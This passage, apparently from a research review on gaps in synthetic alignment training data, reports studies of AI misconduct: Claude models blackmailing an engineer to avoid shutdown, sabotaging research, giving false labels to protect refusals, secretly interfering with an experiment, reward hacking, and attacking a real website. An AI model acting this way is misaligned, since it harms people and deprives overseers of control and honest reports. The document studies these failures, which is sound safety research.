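Without a check that each task was relevant to its article, however, the challenger drifted into generic tasks that exploited the reward. Without a length penalty, the solver's answers kept getting longer because the judge tended to score long answers higher. Kwan and colleagues found that the weak point was more in writing good criteria than in applying them.

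A constitution doesn't contain the answer to a particular dilemma the way an article about a historical event contains much of what a good answer should include. A judge can learn from the constitution that honesty and respect for confidentiality both matter, but still has to decide what the bookkeeping agent should do about the founder's son. Any mistake that the judge and the solver share also wouldn't lower the pass rate.

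### Why a half-right target suits mathematics better

The target would still be a problem even with a perfect checker. The next table applies both rewards to the bookkeeping scenario. The R-Zero column omits the penalty for repetition, and the *Absolute Zero* column assumes a checker that can identify the right response.

| What the model does | R-Zero's reward | *Absolute Zero*'s reward |
|---|---|---|
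| Always notices the second salary and raises it | 0 | 0 |
| Never notices it | 0 | 0 |
| Misses it once in 1,000 attempts | 0.002 | 0.001 |
| Asks the founder half the time, tells the board the other half | 1 | undefined if both are acceptable |

The second and third rows matter most for safety, but both rewards push the challenger away from them. A model that never notices the second salary gives the same kind of answer every time, which *R-Zero* treats as a sign that the problem is too easy and *Absolute Zero* treats as a sign that it is too hard. A failure that occurs once in 1,000 attempts would appear in only about 1% of ten-answer sets.

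R-Zero would give the model the most practice on the last case, in which both responses may be reasonable, and would then train it towards whichever response happened to be more common in ten samples. When sampled answers differ in mathematics, some of them are usually wrong, but in ethics there may also be more than one good answer, or the right choice may depend on facts the scenario leaves out.

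Yu, Mou and colleagues (2026) argue in *Toward LLM Self-Play Under Data Scarcity* that without an observable measure of success, a challenger can't match its tasks to what its solver is ready to learn, so the tasks may swing between trivial and impossible. They support this argument with earlier work but did not test it on ethical scenarios.

The published pipelines for alignment data should be less prone to the rapid narrowing seen under R-Zero, which came from training the challenger on a reward. In the procedure of Kutasov and colleagues, Claude writes scenarios from instructions and is not trained to write ones that another model answers inconsistently. R-Zero's result therefore doesn't predict what will happen under that procedure, but it would become much more relevant if a developer began to reward a generator for finding scenarios that a model handles badly.

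### Which remedies could carry over

Some of the remedies don't depend on knowing the right answer, so they could be used for medical confidentiality as well as algebra. A generator could keep a memory of earlier scenarios, or write with random words blocked. Comparing skills would be harder to transfer. It works because a maths problem can be reduced to a program, and Li and colleagues acknowledge that it may fail in subjects that are difficult to formalise. For dilemmas, an equivalent method would have to ignore names and occupations and compare the temptations, conflicting duties and possible harms.

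An archive also needs a set of categories. Mishra's 128 clusters came from a large existing collection of problems, and the method assigns every new problem to the nearest cluster, even if it belongs to none of them. Categories of alignment scenarios based on what a model already writes would have the same weakness. If no category covers AI agents that discover fraud, the archive can't show that this category is missing.

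Outside examples can widen the range of what a model writes, even when nothing can be checked. Yu and colleagues had models write 1,000 requests under each of several conditions and measured their variety with the Vendi score. Without any examples, the most varied of four models scored 12.0. Prompts that drew on a whole set of starting examples raised the score to 29.1, compared with 20.0 for a sample of 175 examples from that set. Methods that built on a few examples at a time, or rewrote a single one, scored closer to the examples themselves. The requests were general, and the score doesn't measure whether any particular rare situation appeared, but how a developer uses its examples evidently matters, as well as whether it has them.

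## What models do in situations their training left out

In up to 96% of runs of Anthropic's 2025 blackmail test, Claude Opus 4 threatened to reveal an engineer's affair to avoid being shut down. Kutasov and colleagues now attribute this largely to a coverage gap, a kind of situation that occurs in use but is nearly absent from the training data. Customers had begun to use Claude as an agent that could act through software tools, but the vast majority of its alignment training was ordinary chat without tools.

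This is the best-documented case of a model misbehaving in a kind of situation it had not been trained on. But the same research is some of the best evidence that a model doesn't need training on every kind of situation, because training on conversations in which Claude only gives advice nearly eliminated the behaviour.

### The evidence for a gap

Kutasov and colleagues started with three possible explanations. The rewards in Claude's behavioural training might have accidentally encouraged such conduct. Bad habits might have spread from training in skills such as coding. Or the safety training might have had a gap, so that the model fell back on its pretraining prior. Pretraining text includes a lot of science fiction, and a prompt about an AI facing shutdown resembles the opening of a dramatic story, which a model without better guidance might continue the way such stories usually go.

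Kutasov and colleagues found fairly direct evidence against the idea that badly designed rewards had encouraged blackmail. They ran a smaller version of the later training, focused on alignment data, on a small Claude model. If the rewards had been at fault, misconduct should have increased. Instead, it fell slightly and levelled off early, as one would expect from training that was harmless but mostly irrelevant.

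Two other experiments support the idea of a fallback. In a test that gave Claude Sonnet 4 a chance to sabotage cancer research, the model behaved much better when the scenario called the AI "Claude" than when it used a randomly chosen name. This suggests that safety training had partly tied good conduct to one character, although the rate of sabotage was still quite high under the name Claude. The second experiment changed the prior directly. A pretrained model wrote 14 million tokens of stories about AIs that act in line with Claude's constitution, and the team trained a pretrained model on these stories before training it on a standard set of chats. None of the stories targeted blackmail or the other tests, but the resulting model misbehaved significantly less than one trained without the stories.

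The success of the stories is only indirect evidence for a gap, because a remedy can work without showing what caused the problem. The experiments also provide little evidence about the training that builds skills. The smaller run focused on alignment data, and a later set of reinforcement learning runs used only tasks that target harmlessness. If training on coding had contributed to the blackmail, neither would have shown it.

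The gap also had little to do with what Claude could write. When the team asked for scenarios in which an AI is tempted to act unethically to reach its goal, Claude produced tens of thousands. The training lacked agents with tools because developers had not included them, and chat data had been enough for earlier models. The blackmail is therefore good evidence that a gap in training data can cause harm, but not that harm follows when a model generating its own training data rarely proposes a situation.

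### Practice close to the test and far from it

The obvious remedy was to train the model on situations like the test. Kutasov and colleagues measured the results with three honeypot evaluations, which give a model a chance to do something harmful while apparently unobserved. In these, the model could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 did so in 22% of runs on average.

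| Extra training for Claude Sonnet 4 | Tokens | Harmful runs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 22% |
| Situations like the test, with harmless responses | 30 million | 15% |
| Situations like the test, with better-reasoned responses | about 30 million | about 3% |
| More of the same | about 85 million | about 1% |
| "Difficult advice" | 3 million | about 1% |

A judge model selected about 10,000 transcripts in which the AI resisted temptations very similar to those in the test. Surprisingly, training on them removed less than a third of the misconduct (second row). A model can therefore train on thousands of examples of a situation and still handle it badly. Selecting transcripts with the preference model from Claude's own training worked even less well. The team thinks this preference model, like Claude, was poor at judging what counts as good behaviour in such a setting.

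Claude wrote the better-reasoned responses with a temporary instruction in its prompt to think about the role of AI agents, act openly and respect established rules. The team removed the instruction before training. In one response written without it, an AI that assesses damaged fishing boats analyses its goals at length before declining to sabotage a rival system. In a response written with the instruction, an AI explains that changing performance data would be falsification and plans to object through proper channels. Both AIs behave acceptably, but the model can learn more from the second response.

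Training this close to the test has a serious drawback, because it can remove the symptom that the test detects and leave the underlying problem. It lowered the honeypot scores but did not reduce misconduct on a broader automated assessment. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a released model whose training included such scenarios, blackmailed almost never. In situations far from its training, however, it still misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5. (The two models differ in many other ways, so this comparison only fits the explanation.)

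The "difficult advice" data, in which the user faces the dilemma, is much less like the tests. Three million tokens of it matched the result from 85 million tokens of imitation tests, a gain in efficiency that Anthropic puts at 28-fold. The model trained on it also did best on the overall measure of misconduct in the broader assessment, so practice in discussing other people's dilemmas had carried over to Claude's own actions.

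The team then removed steps from the procedure that produced this data. Without the review that made the prompts more natural, the rate of harmful runs was 2%, which is within the margin of error. Without the final rewrite, which brings each answer closer to the constitution, it was 19%, barely better than no extra training. The quality of the answers therefore mattered much more than the polish of the prompts. The team reports no test that varied the range of dilemmas, so it is unclear how many kinds were needed.

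### Documents, stories and unused tools

Kutasov and colleagues also tried teaching the constitution through documents instead of conversations. Claude wrote blog posts, academic papers, podcast transcripts and other texts about the constitution, plus stories about AIs with good judgement. Training on a large mixture of these lowered the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. In separate experiments, the rate was still falling when the collection reached 350 million tokens.

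That is a large improvement to get from training on material that resembles neither the test nor a conversation, but a model that blackmails in one run out of five is not safe. The models also learned the lesson incompletely, since after this training they gave different answers when asked what Claude believes and what they themselves believe. Even Claude Opus 4.5 showed such a gap.

The improvement lasted through later training. The team prepared four versions of a small Claude model, three with constitutional documents and one without, and put all four through reinforcement learning. The versions that started out better behaved stayed better behaved than the others.

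Another experiment added tool descriptions and longer, more varied system prompts to training tasks without changing the user's requests. The original tasks covered many topics, but nearly all consisted of a harmful request with a short system prompt or none. Mixing in the modified tasks made the model's honeypot scores improve slightly but noticeably faster, even though the model never needed the tools.

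This suggests that training data can have gaps in format as well as in subject. A set of scenarios that covers every topic in ethics may still teach a model to behave well only in short chats. Fixing this takes little work, because a program can add tool descriptions to existing scenarios without anyone thinking of a new dilemma. But the team changed the tools and the system prompts together, so the experiment does not separate their effects.

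### Learning the principle before the examples

Training examples alone often fit more than one principle. *Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model whose training chats express a preference for cream cheese over Brie. The model could learn to favour affordable things, American things or just cream cheese.

The researchers wrote two model specs that endorsed the same preferences, one on grounds of affordability and the other on grounds of American culture. They trained one copy of a small Llama model on documents about each spec, then trained both copies on identical chats about cheese. The copy trained on the affordability documents then preferred cheaper options in art, transport and fashion, while the copy trained on the American culture documents took more pro-American positions on political questions. If this works reliably, gaps in the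 examples matter less, because the model can learn from the documents how to extend the examples it has.

It works less reliably than the first experiment suggests. *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* repeated it on six open models and asked whether documents and examples together do more than the sum of their separate effects. For a trait T, such as how often the model prefers affordable things, that requires

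T(both) − T(examples only) − T(documents only) + T(neither) > 0

Suppose a model prefers the cheaper option 40% of the time with neither kind of training, 45% with only the chats, 50% with only the documents and 70% with both. The chats alone add 5 percentage points and the documents alone add 10, but together they add 30. That is 15 more than the sum of their separate effects, so the documents have changed what the model learns from the chats. Of 12 tests for this extra effect (two specs on six models), six gave a clearly positive result, one was marginal and five showed no clear effect. The documents alone often changed the models' preferences.

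Li and colleagues found a much larger effect on agents. They wrote a spec about self-preservation that explains, for example, how fear of being shut down can distort judgement. They trained two open models on documents about the spec and then on short conversations that show the desired behaviour. By contrast, they tested the models on long tasks with tools, in which the model finds information that the company may replace it.

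| Training | Qwen2.5-32B: harmful runs | Qwen3-32B: harmful runs |
|---|---|---|
| Before alignment training | 68% | 54% |
| Conversations with written-out reasoning | 48% | 14% |
| Documents about the spec, then conversations | 5% | 7% |

Neither the documents nor the conversations came close to this on their own. The advantage of combining them shrank as the number of conversations grew, at least for Qwen3-32B. With up to 80,000 conversations that included written-out reasoning, that model reached almost zero without any documents, so in its case the documents mainly reduced the number of conversations needed.

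*Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* confirmed the main result, measuring 3.3% harmful runs in the Qwen2.5 model that Li and colleagues had released. It also found that bad examples could undo much of the benefit. When the researchers trained their own version and reversed the advice in 2% of the conversations, harmful runs rose from 6% to 31%. With 20% reversed, the rate returned to its level before training. The documents still helped, since a model trained without them reached 65% with 2% of the conversations reversed.

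Li and colleagues also tested whether a spec should list more cases or explain its reasons. They began with five rules, then either added explanations of the values behind them or split them into many narrower rules, keeping the two longer versions the same length. Both versions reduced harmful behaviour, but the explanations did more to stop models from twisting a safety rule into an excuse for doing harm. Qwen2.5 did this in 20% of cases with the five rules alone, 12% with the narrower rules and 2% with the explanations. For Qwen3, the figures were 6%, 2% and 0%. These results give some support to Anthropic's view that a model can apply a reason in a situation that no rule anticipated.

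### How far the effect travels

In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) ran the largest test by number of situations. They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch and varied what the training text said about AI. For some models, about 1% of the text was synthetic documents in which an AI in a high-stakes situation does the right thing or the wrong thing. They then gave each model questions that describe a situation and offer two possible actions.

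The researchers had generated documents about similar situations for 2,671 of the questions, with an average of more than 2,700 documents of each kind per question. They had generated none for another 1,503. The table gives the share of harmful choices before any later alignment training.

| Training text | Situations with matching documents | Situations without |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 45% | 40% |
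| Ordinary text with most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about badly behaved AIs added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about well-behaved AIs added | 9% | 6% |

The good examples improved behaviour about as much in situations without matching documents as in situations with them, but the bad examples had no effect in situations without matching documents. The difference also persisted after later training. With a system prompt calling for helpful, honest and harmless behaviour, the model with good examples chose the harmful action 9% of the time on the first set of questions, compared with 34% for the model trained on ordinary text.

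The experiment tested small models on questions with two options, and answering these is much easier than spotting a temptation during a long task. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote both sets of questions, drawing on writing about AI safety. A situation that Claude would never propose is therefore likely to be missing from both sets, and the experiment can't measure how a model would handle it.

In *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, OpenAI tried the same documents on a more capable model, similar to its o4-mini. It trained one version on 230,000 documents about well-behaved AIs, another on the same number about badly behaved AIs, and a third on neither. It then trained all three in mathematics, coding and reasoning, without any safety training.

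The results depended on how closely the test resembled the documents. On questions like those Tice and colleagues used, the three versions of the model ranked in the expected order, though the differences were smaller. On a range of chat tests, the two versions trained on documents scored about the same as each other, and usually at least as well as the version trained without them. On tests of agents, the three versions' averages did not differ significantly. In one chat test about concern for people's long-term welfare, the model trained on documents about badly behaved AIs did better than the one trained on documents about well-behaved AIs.

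This is strong evidence against relying on such stories alone, but weaker evidence against the methods of Li and colleagues or Kutasov and colleagues, which used documents about the model's own principles and often followed them with examples of good conduct. OpenAI deliberately left out that second stage to isolate the effect of the documents, and says other kinds of documents might generalise better.

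Google DeepMind tried to give Gemini 3 Flash a short list of good traits in two stages. It trained the model first on documents describing Gemini as having the traits, then on single exchanges that showed them in use. The tests differed from this data in at least one major respect. One had the model act as a therapist to a client whose delusions grow over a long conversation. Others gave it tools and a reason to break a rule, or had another model push it for five turns to abandon a trait.

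The chat examples improved behaviour on all the tests, though some of the gains were mild. The documents helped on most of the tests, but only after weeks in which the team got no positive results and often damaged the model's abilities. Early versions of the model could recall the desired traits but didn't reliably show them in conversation.

Two of the team's failures show how gaps in the data can directly cause harm. The team generated examples of the model asking for clarification when a request was vague. Each example was reasonable, but the model started asking for clarification constantly, even about "What is 1+1?", because the data had too few cases where a question was unnecessary. The data also contained no tool calls, and some models became worse at using tools. This can look like good behaviour in a safety test, because a model that has forgotten how to use a tool may invent a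 reason for not using it. Mixing in ordinary training data helped with both the loss of skills and the narrow range of requests.

### Principles described but never practised

*Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* comes closest to a controlled test of a coverage gap. The researchers invented a world in which AI clerks assign crews to trading voyages under a charter. Documents explained all seven rules that can decide which crew is chosen, but the later examples used only five. The models learned those five perfectly. GLM-4.5-Air, the largest model, followed the other two in 53% of cases, compared with 19% without the documents. The documents raised a smaller Gemma model's rate from 26% to 37%. Both gains shrank when the researchers removed worked examples of the two rules from the documents and left only descriptions.

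Training a model to use some rules can even make it use others less. The same researchers invented a programming language, "Python 4", described its rules in documents, and trained models on programs that used only four of them. They then measured how often GLM-4.5-Air used those four rules and four others that it had only read about.

| Training examples | Rules in the examples | Rules left out |
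|---|---|---|
| 0 | 75.8% | 74.6% |
| 256 | 90.4% | 67.8% |
| 1,024 | 91.2% | 49.6% |

With more practice on the first four rules, the model used the missing rules less, and in the smallest model their use fell from 47.7% to 9.2%. These models usually solved the problems another way, so their code could be correct without following the missing rules. If alignment training works this way, a developer who adds many examples of well-covered principles could weaken the model's grasp of those the generator covers poorly.

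However, there is good reason to expect models to generalize more easily in ethics than in Python 4, whose rules are arbitrary. Knowing that each line ends with two semicolons gives a model no reason to write "AND" in capitals. But the principles in a constitution support one another, and someone who understands why blackmail is wrong already knows a good deal about why it's wrong to frame a colleague. The invented rules are therefore an unusually hard test. Most of the results also come from a single training run.

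Training data can also leave a gap in situations it seems to cover well. In one version of the trading world, the crew that the charter favoured was always the cheapest, so the examples couldn't show whether the clerk was following the charter or saving money. A GLM-4.5-Air model that had read about the charter followed it in 90% of later cases where doing so conflicted with saving money. When the researchers replaced 164 of the 8,192 examples with ones in which the clerk chose the cheapest crew against the charter, the figure fell to 13%. The two models endorsed the charter about equally in conversation. A small share of examples that contain a conflict can therefore determine what a model learns from the rest, and asking the model about its principles may not reveal the difference.

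In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) found a similar split between what a model endorses and how it later behaves. They studied reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score by exploiting flaws in a test instead of doing the task. Models that learn to do this can start to misbehave in other ways. Telling a model during training that the hacking is acceptable can prevent this wider misbehavior, so they tried to teach the same idea beforehand with about 56,000 documents.

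The model adopted the idea on every measure, even under hostile questioning. But after it learned to hack coding tests, its misconduct scores ranged from 0.37 to 0.55 across training runs, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for models not trained on the documents. Documents that linked hacking to unrelated ethical opinions did have the intended effect. Jose and Stastny conclude that such documents can add a new association but do not easily override an old one. A description of the right principle may therefore not be enough to fill a gap if the model's pretraining prior already connects the situation with bad behaviour.

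Safe behaviour may also be harder to extend to new tasks than the ability to do them. Slutzky, Slor and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Agentic Safety Fail to Generalize Across Tasks?*, study this in a simple control problem. Let Q describe a task and K(Q) the best way to control a machine for that task. The Lipschitz constant is the largest possible value of

‖K(Q₁) − K(Q₂)‖ / ‖Q₁ − Q₂‖

where ‖·‖ measures the size of a difference. If the constant is 2, a change of 0.1 in the task changes the best solution by at most 0.2, so a solution to one task is a good guide to its neighbours. If the constant is 50, the solution could change by as much as 5. Slutzky and colleagues prove that in many cases the constant is higher when the controller also has to withstand the worst possible disturbances.

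Their experiments fit the theory. A simulated drone and a Llama model working with customer records learned to imitate both a careful teacher and a careless one. The two teachers were about equally easy to copy on practised tasks, but the careful one was considerably harder to copy on new tasks. The proof covers only a simple kind of machine, and the learners copied actions without reasons, whereas reasons made the biggest difference in the work of Kutasov and colleagues.

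### Situations that somebody had thought of

Taken together, the experiments rule out the extreme version of the worry, that a model behaves well only in situations it has practised. Advice to users improved the conduct of agents, and stories that never mentioned blackmail made it less common. Kutasov and colleagues also used models whose pretraining ended before Anthropic published the blackmail test, so those models couldn't have recognised it from their reading. (Later Claude models, which never blackmail in this test, might.)

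But in all of these experiments someone knew roughly what could go wrong. Kutasov and colleagues gave Claude a summary of the failure they wanted to fix before it wrote any "difficult advice". Li and colleagues wrote their spec about self-preservation and then tested self-preservation. The training data covered the concern behind the tests but left out the particular situations in them. If nobody has noticed a gap, there is no such summary or spec to guide the training data.

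*Why Worry About Incorrigible Claude?*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, suggests that a model's moral landscape could have peaks at the exact scenarios it was trained on and troughs where training reached least. One possible trough is very long tasks, since nobody has time to train a model on many examples that each last for years.

New searches keep finding failures. Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, looked for them in simulated workplaces after Anthropic had largely fixed the blackmail. In one scenario, a company ordered an experiment that its AI agent had objected to. Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly interfered in 11 of 20 runs. Ten of the other models never interfered secretly in 200 runs, although most sometimes intervened openly without permission.

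In another scenario, Lynch and colleagues asked Claude models to label whether an AI had followed its operator's instructions. In all 18 transcripts, the AI had refused on ethical grounds to help with mass surveillance or with experiments meant to distress other AIs. When told that a truthful label would train future models not to refuse, Claude Mythos Preview gave the false label in 85.6% of calls. The rate fell to 16.7% when the prompt reversed this consequence. A stricter definition of following instructions also reduced the rate, to 6.7%, mostly because the model declined to give any label.

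This looks more like a learned value applied too broadly than a fallback on science fiction. The models' written reasoning often described the refusal as right and the label as a way to protect it. If that interpretation is right, a model can apply good principles in a new situation and still behave badly, because it has not learned how those principles should give way to honest reporting. Lynch and colleagues caution that they deliberately searched for failures and chose transcripts likely to provoke Claude. It's also not public whether Claude's training included similar labelling tasks, so it's uncertain whether a gap in training caused these failures.

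Models occasionally face situations that nobody designed. In some of Anthropic's tests, Claude models were told that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the open internet. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* reports that Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company's website in four runs and that Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious software package. The models lacked the safeguards of released products and had false information about where they were, so the incidents are weak evidence of how they would behave in normal use. The incidents do show how easily real events can produce a combination of circumstances that a list of test scenarios leaves out.

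No published work appears to have measured whether a model fails more often in situations it is less likely to propose itself, which is the most important question here. OpenAI compared tests at different distances from its documents, and *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* compared practised rules with unpractised ones, but neither measured how likely the model was to come up with each test situation. Models may well fail more often in situations they rarely propose, since a situation that is rare in pretraining text may be both hard to think of and hard to handle. But a model can also fail in situations it proposes easily, as Claude did when it failed the blackmail test even though it could write thousands of similar scenarios.

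## What the generated data can reveal about its own gaps

A developer has to know which situations the training data left out before testing a model in them. The easiest place to look is the generated dataset. A developer can score how much the scenarios differ from one another and estimate how often the generator would still produce something new. Both calculations expose repetition, but neither uses information about the situations users will bring.

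### Diversity scores

Most diversity scores start from embeddings, lists of numbers that a model assigns to texts so that related texts get similar lists. The simplest score is the average distance between embeddings over all pairs of texts. Su, Wegmann and colleagues (2026) compared 21 such scores in *Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings*. They found that researchers use the average distance most often, and they recommend against it.

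One problem with average distance is that it rewards extremes. Mironov and Prokhorenkova (2024), in *Measuring Diversity*, place 16 points in a unit square. The average distance between points is 0.91, the highest possible, when four points sit on each corner, but only 0.71 in an arrangement that looks more diverse. So the score can reach its maximum while the middle of the square is empty. If the points were scenarios, the highest-scoring set would contain only four dilemmas, each repeated four times.

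The average distance also barely changes when types are added to a set that already has many. Suppose scenarios of the same type have distance 0, scenarios of different types have distance 1, and there are m equally common types. The average distance is then about 1 − 1/m, which is 0.99 for 100 types and 0.995 for 200.

Friedman and Dieng (2022), in *The Vendi Score*, propose a measure that doubles when the number of types doubles. For n scenarios, it starts from a table K with n rows and n columns. Each entry is the similarity of two scenarios, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical. Dividing K by n gives a matrix whose eigenvalues λ are never negative and add up to 1. They behave like shares of the set, one for each independent way in which the scenarios vary. The score is the exponential of their entropy:

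Vendi score = exp(−Σ λ log λ)

| Four scenarios | Eigenvalues of K/4 | Entropy | Vendi score |
|---|---|---|---|
| All different | ¼, ¼, ¼, ¼ | log 4 | 4 |
| Two pairs of duplicates | ½, ½, 0, 0 | log 2 | 2 |
| All identical | 1, 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 1 |

This effective number of different scenarios is the score that showed the narrowing in R-Zero's problems.

A set of scenarios can have a high Vendi score and still miss a region, because the calculation compares the scenarios only with one another. Four unrelated dilemmas about faked expenses, a hidden safety defect, a patient's file and a plagiarised report score 4. If the dilemma about the charity's bookkeeping agent replaces the one about the plagiarised report, the set still scores 4. Friedman and Dieng state explicitly that the score measures a set's own diversity and not its relation to any reference.

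Rare types also hardly affect the Vendi score. Suppose 9,999 scenarios are spread evenly over 100 unrelated types, and one more scenario is the only example of a 101st. The score is 100.06. Deleting that one example lowers it to 100, a change too small to notice.

The score also has smaller faults. Mironov and Prokhorenkova give a case in which it falls from 1.941 to 1.916 when one of three points moves further from the other two. They require a good measure to rise when items move apart, penalise duplicates and change smoothly. No existing measure they examined met all three requirements. They constructed two that do, but both take far too long to compute in practice.

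Su and colleagues tested the scores on sets of 10,000 Wikipedia sentences. The sets differed in how many topics they covered, how evenly the sentences were spread over the topics, or how unrelated the topics were. A score that always ranked the sets correctly would have a correlation of 1. Graph Entropy, which treats the texts as a network, did best overall with an average of 0.88, while the Vendi score averaged 0.77. No score responded to only one of the three properties, so a developer can't tell from a drop whether topics have disappeared or the sentences are just spread less evenly over them. The number of topics also varied in steps of ten, from 10 to 50, and differences that large are much easier to detect than the loss of a single topic.

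### The chance that the next scenario is new

A different calculation uses only counts. The statistician I. J. Good published it in 1953 and credited it to Alan Turing. Sort n scenarios into types, and let f₁ be the number of types that occur exactly once. The Good–Turing estimate is

chance that the next scenario is of a new type ≈ f₁ / n

If 1,000 scenarios include 40 types that appear only once, the estimate is 40/1,000, or 4%. The other 960 scenarios could belong to ten types or to 400 without changing the estimate.

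The reason is a symmetry. Imagine drawing one more scenario, which makes n + 1. The last one is of a new type exactly when no other scenario shares its type. But any of the n + 1 could equally well have come last, so the chance of this is the expected share of scenarios that are the only one of their type. In symbols, a type with probability q occurs exactly once in n + 1 draws with probability (n + 1) × q(1 − q)ⁿ. Adding over all types and dividing by n + 1 gives

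expected number of types seen once in n + 1 draws / (n + 1) = Σ q(1 − q)ⁿ

The right-hand side is the chance of missing a type n times and then drawing it, summed over types. *Forking* (2026), a study of overfitting, uses this identity. A developer has only n samples and so uses f₁/n, which is slightly too high on average. In *An Upper Bound on the Probability*, Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas (2026) simulated 20 equally likely types. After 50 draws, the average estimate was 8.1% and the true chance of a new type was 7.7%.

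A single estimate can be further off. According to *Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation* (2017), the mean squared error is at most about 0.618/n for any distribution. With 1,000 scenarios, the typical error is therefore at most about 2.5 percentage points.

The estimate helps the developer decide when to stop generating scenarios. If it is 4%, another 100 scenarios should include about four that are of new types. If it is 0.1%, they will usually include none, and the developer would do better to change the prompt than to generate more samples.

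However, it does not give the number of missing types. *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) describes a simple estimate of the total number of types, k × n / (n − f₁), where k is the number of types seen, though the paper goes on to use a hybrid estimator of its own. If the 1,000 scenarios fell into 150 types, the simple estimate would be about 156, leaving only six missing. But each of those six would have to make up about 0.6% of the output, and 1,000 draws would almost never miss a type that common. The missing 4% is more likely to consist of many rare types. There could be 400 types at 1 in 10,000 each, or 40,000 at 1 in 1,000,000, and the counts would look much the same.

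The derivation also assumes independent draws, so it fails for a generator that names 100 types and then writes 100 scenarios for each. No type occurs once, so the estimate is 0%, even though the next type it named might well be new. A better approach is to repeat the naming step with fresh copies of the model and count the types that appear in only one list. Removing duplicates causes the opposite error, because if only one scenario of each type is kept, every type occurs once and the estimate is 100%.

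Even ordinary text departs from the assumption. *Forking* used the method to predict how often a familiar pair or triple of tokens would be followed by a token that had never followed it before. The predictions were 86% to 94% of the true rate. One likely cause is that words cluster within documents, so a rare continuation tends to appear several times or not at all.

### New to the generator or new to the world

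The 4% is the total probability of the unseen types in the generator's output, not in users' conversations. A bookkeeping dilemma that the generator writes once in 1,000,000 samples adds 0.0001 percentage points, even if it makes up 1 in 10,000 real conversations, and a dilemma it never writes adds nothing. If a generator can write only ten dilemmas, it will soon have repeated them all, and the estimate will fall to zero.

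In *Evaluating the Unseen Capabilities*, Li, Xin and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-3.5, now an old model, 3,000 times for 50 human diseases and checked the names against a medical reference list. The model named 268 different diseases of particular parts of the body. A refined version of Good–Turing estimated that a hundred times more requests would raise the total to only 278, so the model had already named 96% of the estimated total. The reference list has 6,036 such diseases, of which the model had named about 4%.

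The method was not at fault. When Li and colleagues hid part of the answers to a similar request for mathematical theorems, the method closely predicted how many new theorems the hidden part contained. A Llama model given the same request for diseases named 875, so GPT-3.5's total reflected how that model answers more than how difficult the task is. Clearer instructions and sampling with more randomness also raised the totals for theorems. Such an estimate therefore applies only to one model with one prompt and one set of sampling rules.

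For loops that retrain on accepted outputs, Avestimehr and colleagues call the Good–Turing estimator a diagnostic of diversity within a batch. It estimates the chance that the next output is new to the current batch, but progress depends on the chance that the output is valid and new to everything the loop has accepted so far.

Suppose 30 of the 40 types seen once are already in the archive from earlier rounds, six of the others are not real dilemmas, and every type seen more than once is also in the archive. Good–Turing still gives 4%, but only four of the 1,000 scenarios, or 0.4%, add anything. A developer with an archive can count these directly to get an unbiased estimate of the rate of useful discoveries. But both figures come from the generator's own output, so neither includes valid dilemmas that the generator can't produce. Forecasts of what a larger sample would add hold only until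 retraining changes the generator.

### Blind-spot mass

The same arithmetic answers a different question when the samples come from real use. Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas explain this with software defects. A fuzzer tests a program by feeding it automatically generated inputs. If f₁ defects appear exactly once in n observations, f₁/n estimates the chance that the fuzzer's next observation is of a new defect, which depends on how the fuzzer generates inputs. But if the n observations are real users' encounters with defects, they can read f₁/n as a cautious estimate of how often a user will meet a defect that testing missed. A scenario generator is like the fuzzer, so an f₁/n calculated from its scenarios depends on how it generates them.

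Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh (2026), in *Blind-Spot Mass*, apply this idea to machine learning and extend it to situations that have some data but too little. They define

B_n(τ) = Σ P(x) × 1[N_n(x) < τ]

Here x is a type of situation, P(x) is how often it occurs in deployment, and N_n(x) is how many of n samples are of that type. The bracket is 1 if N_n(x) is below the threshold τ and 0 otherwise. With τ = 5, the blind-spot mass is the share of real use that falls in types with fewer than five examples. With τ = 1, it is the share that falls in types with no examples, which Good–Turing estimates as f₁/n.

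Pal and colleagues applied the measure to recordings from wearable motion sensors, cut into short windows, and to hospital records. One set of recordings had 1,674 windows of 12 activities, such as walking and falling, which they subdivided by the sensor's tilt and the intensity of movement. They sorted 275 hospital admissions by the first four digits of the main diagnosis code. B(5) was 0.949 in both cases, which they take as a sign that large blind spots are a general property of deployed systems.

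That conclusion is too strong for the evidence. Although the theory uses Good–Turing, the reported figures don't. They use each type's share of the sample in place of P(x), so a type with no examples gets a probability of zero. With τ = 1, this method would therefore always give a blind-spot mass of zero. The hospital figure means that about 261 of the 275 admissions had a diagnosis code that appeared in fewer than five admissions. The samples were also controlled recordings and a small public extract of hospital data, which may not match what a released product would encounter.

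The definition is still the right one for coverage gaps because it weights each type by how often it occurs in use. For generated alignment data, a developer would need to count N(x) in the training scenarios and estimate P(x) from a separate set of real conversations. Pal and colleagues also propose multiplying each term by a weight for the harm at stake. In their example, forward falls make up 7.3% of the windows and going upstairs makes up 8.0%, but falls contribute more to the total because their weight is 1.0 and the weight for going upstairs is 0.6. Without such weights, the bookkeeping dilemma would add only 0.01 percentage points to the blind-spot mass, however serious the fraud.

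A large blind-spot mass does not by itself mean that a model will behave badly. Pal and colleagues split overall accuracy into two parts:

accuracy = (1 − B) × accuracy on well-covered types + B × accuracy on the rest

Suppose B, the share of situations that the generated data doesn't cover well, is 20%. A model that acts well in 99% of well-covered situations but only 70% of the others acts well 93.2% of the time overall. If the model generalises perfectly from the well-covered situations to the others, B makes no difference.

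### Who decides what counts as a type

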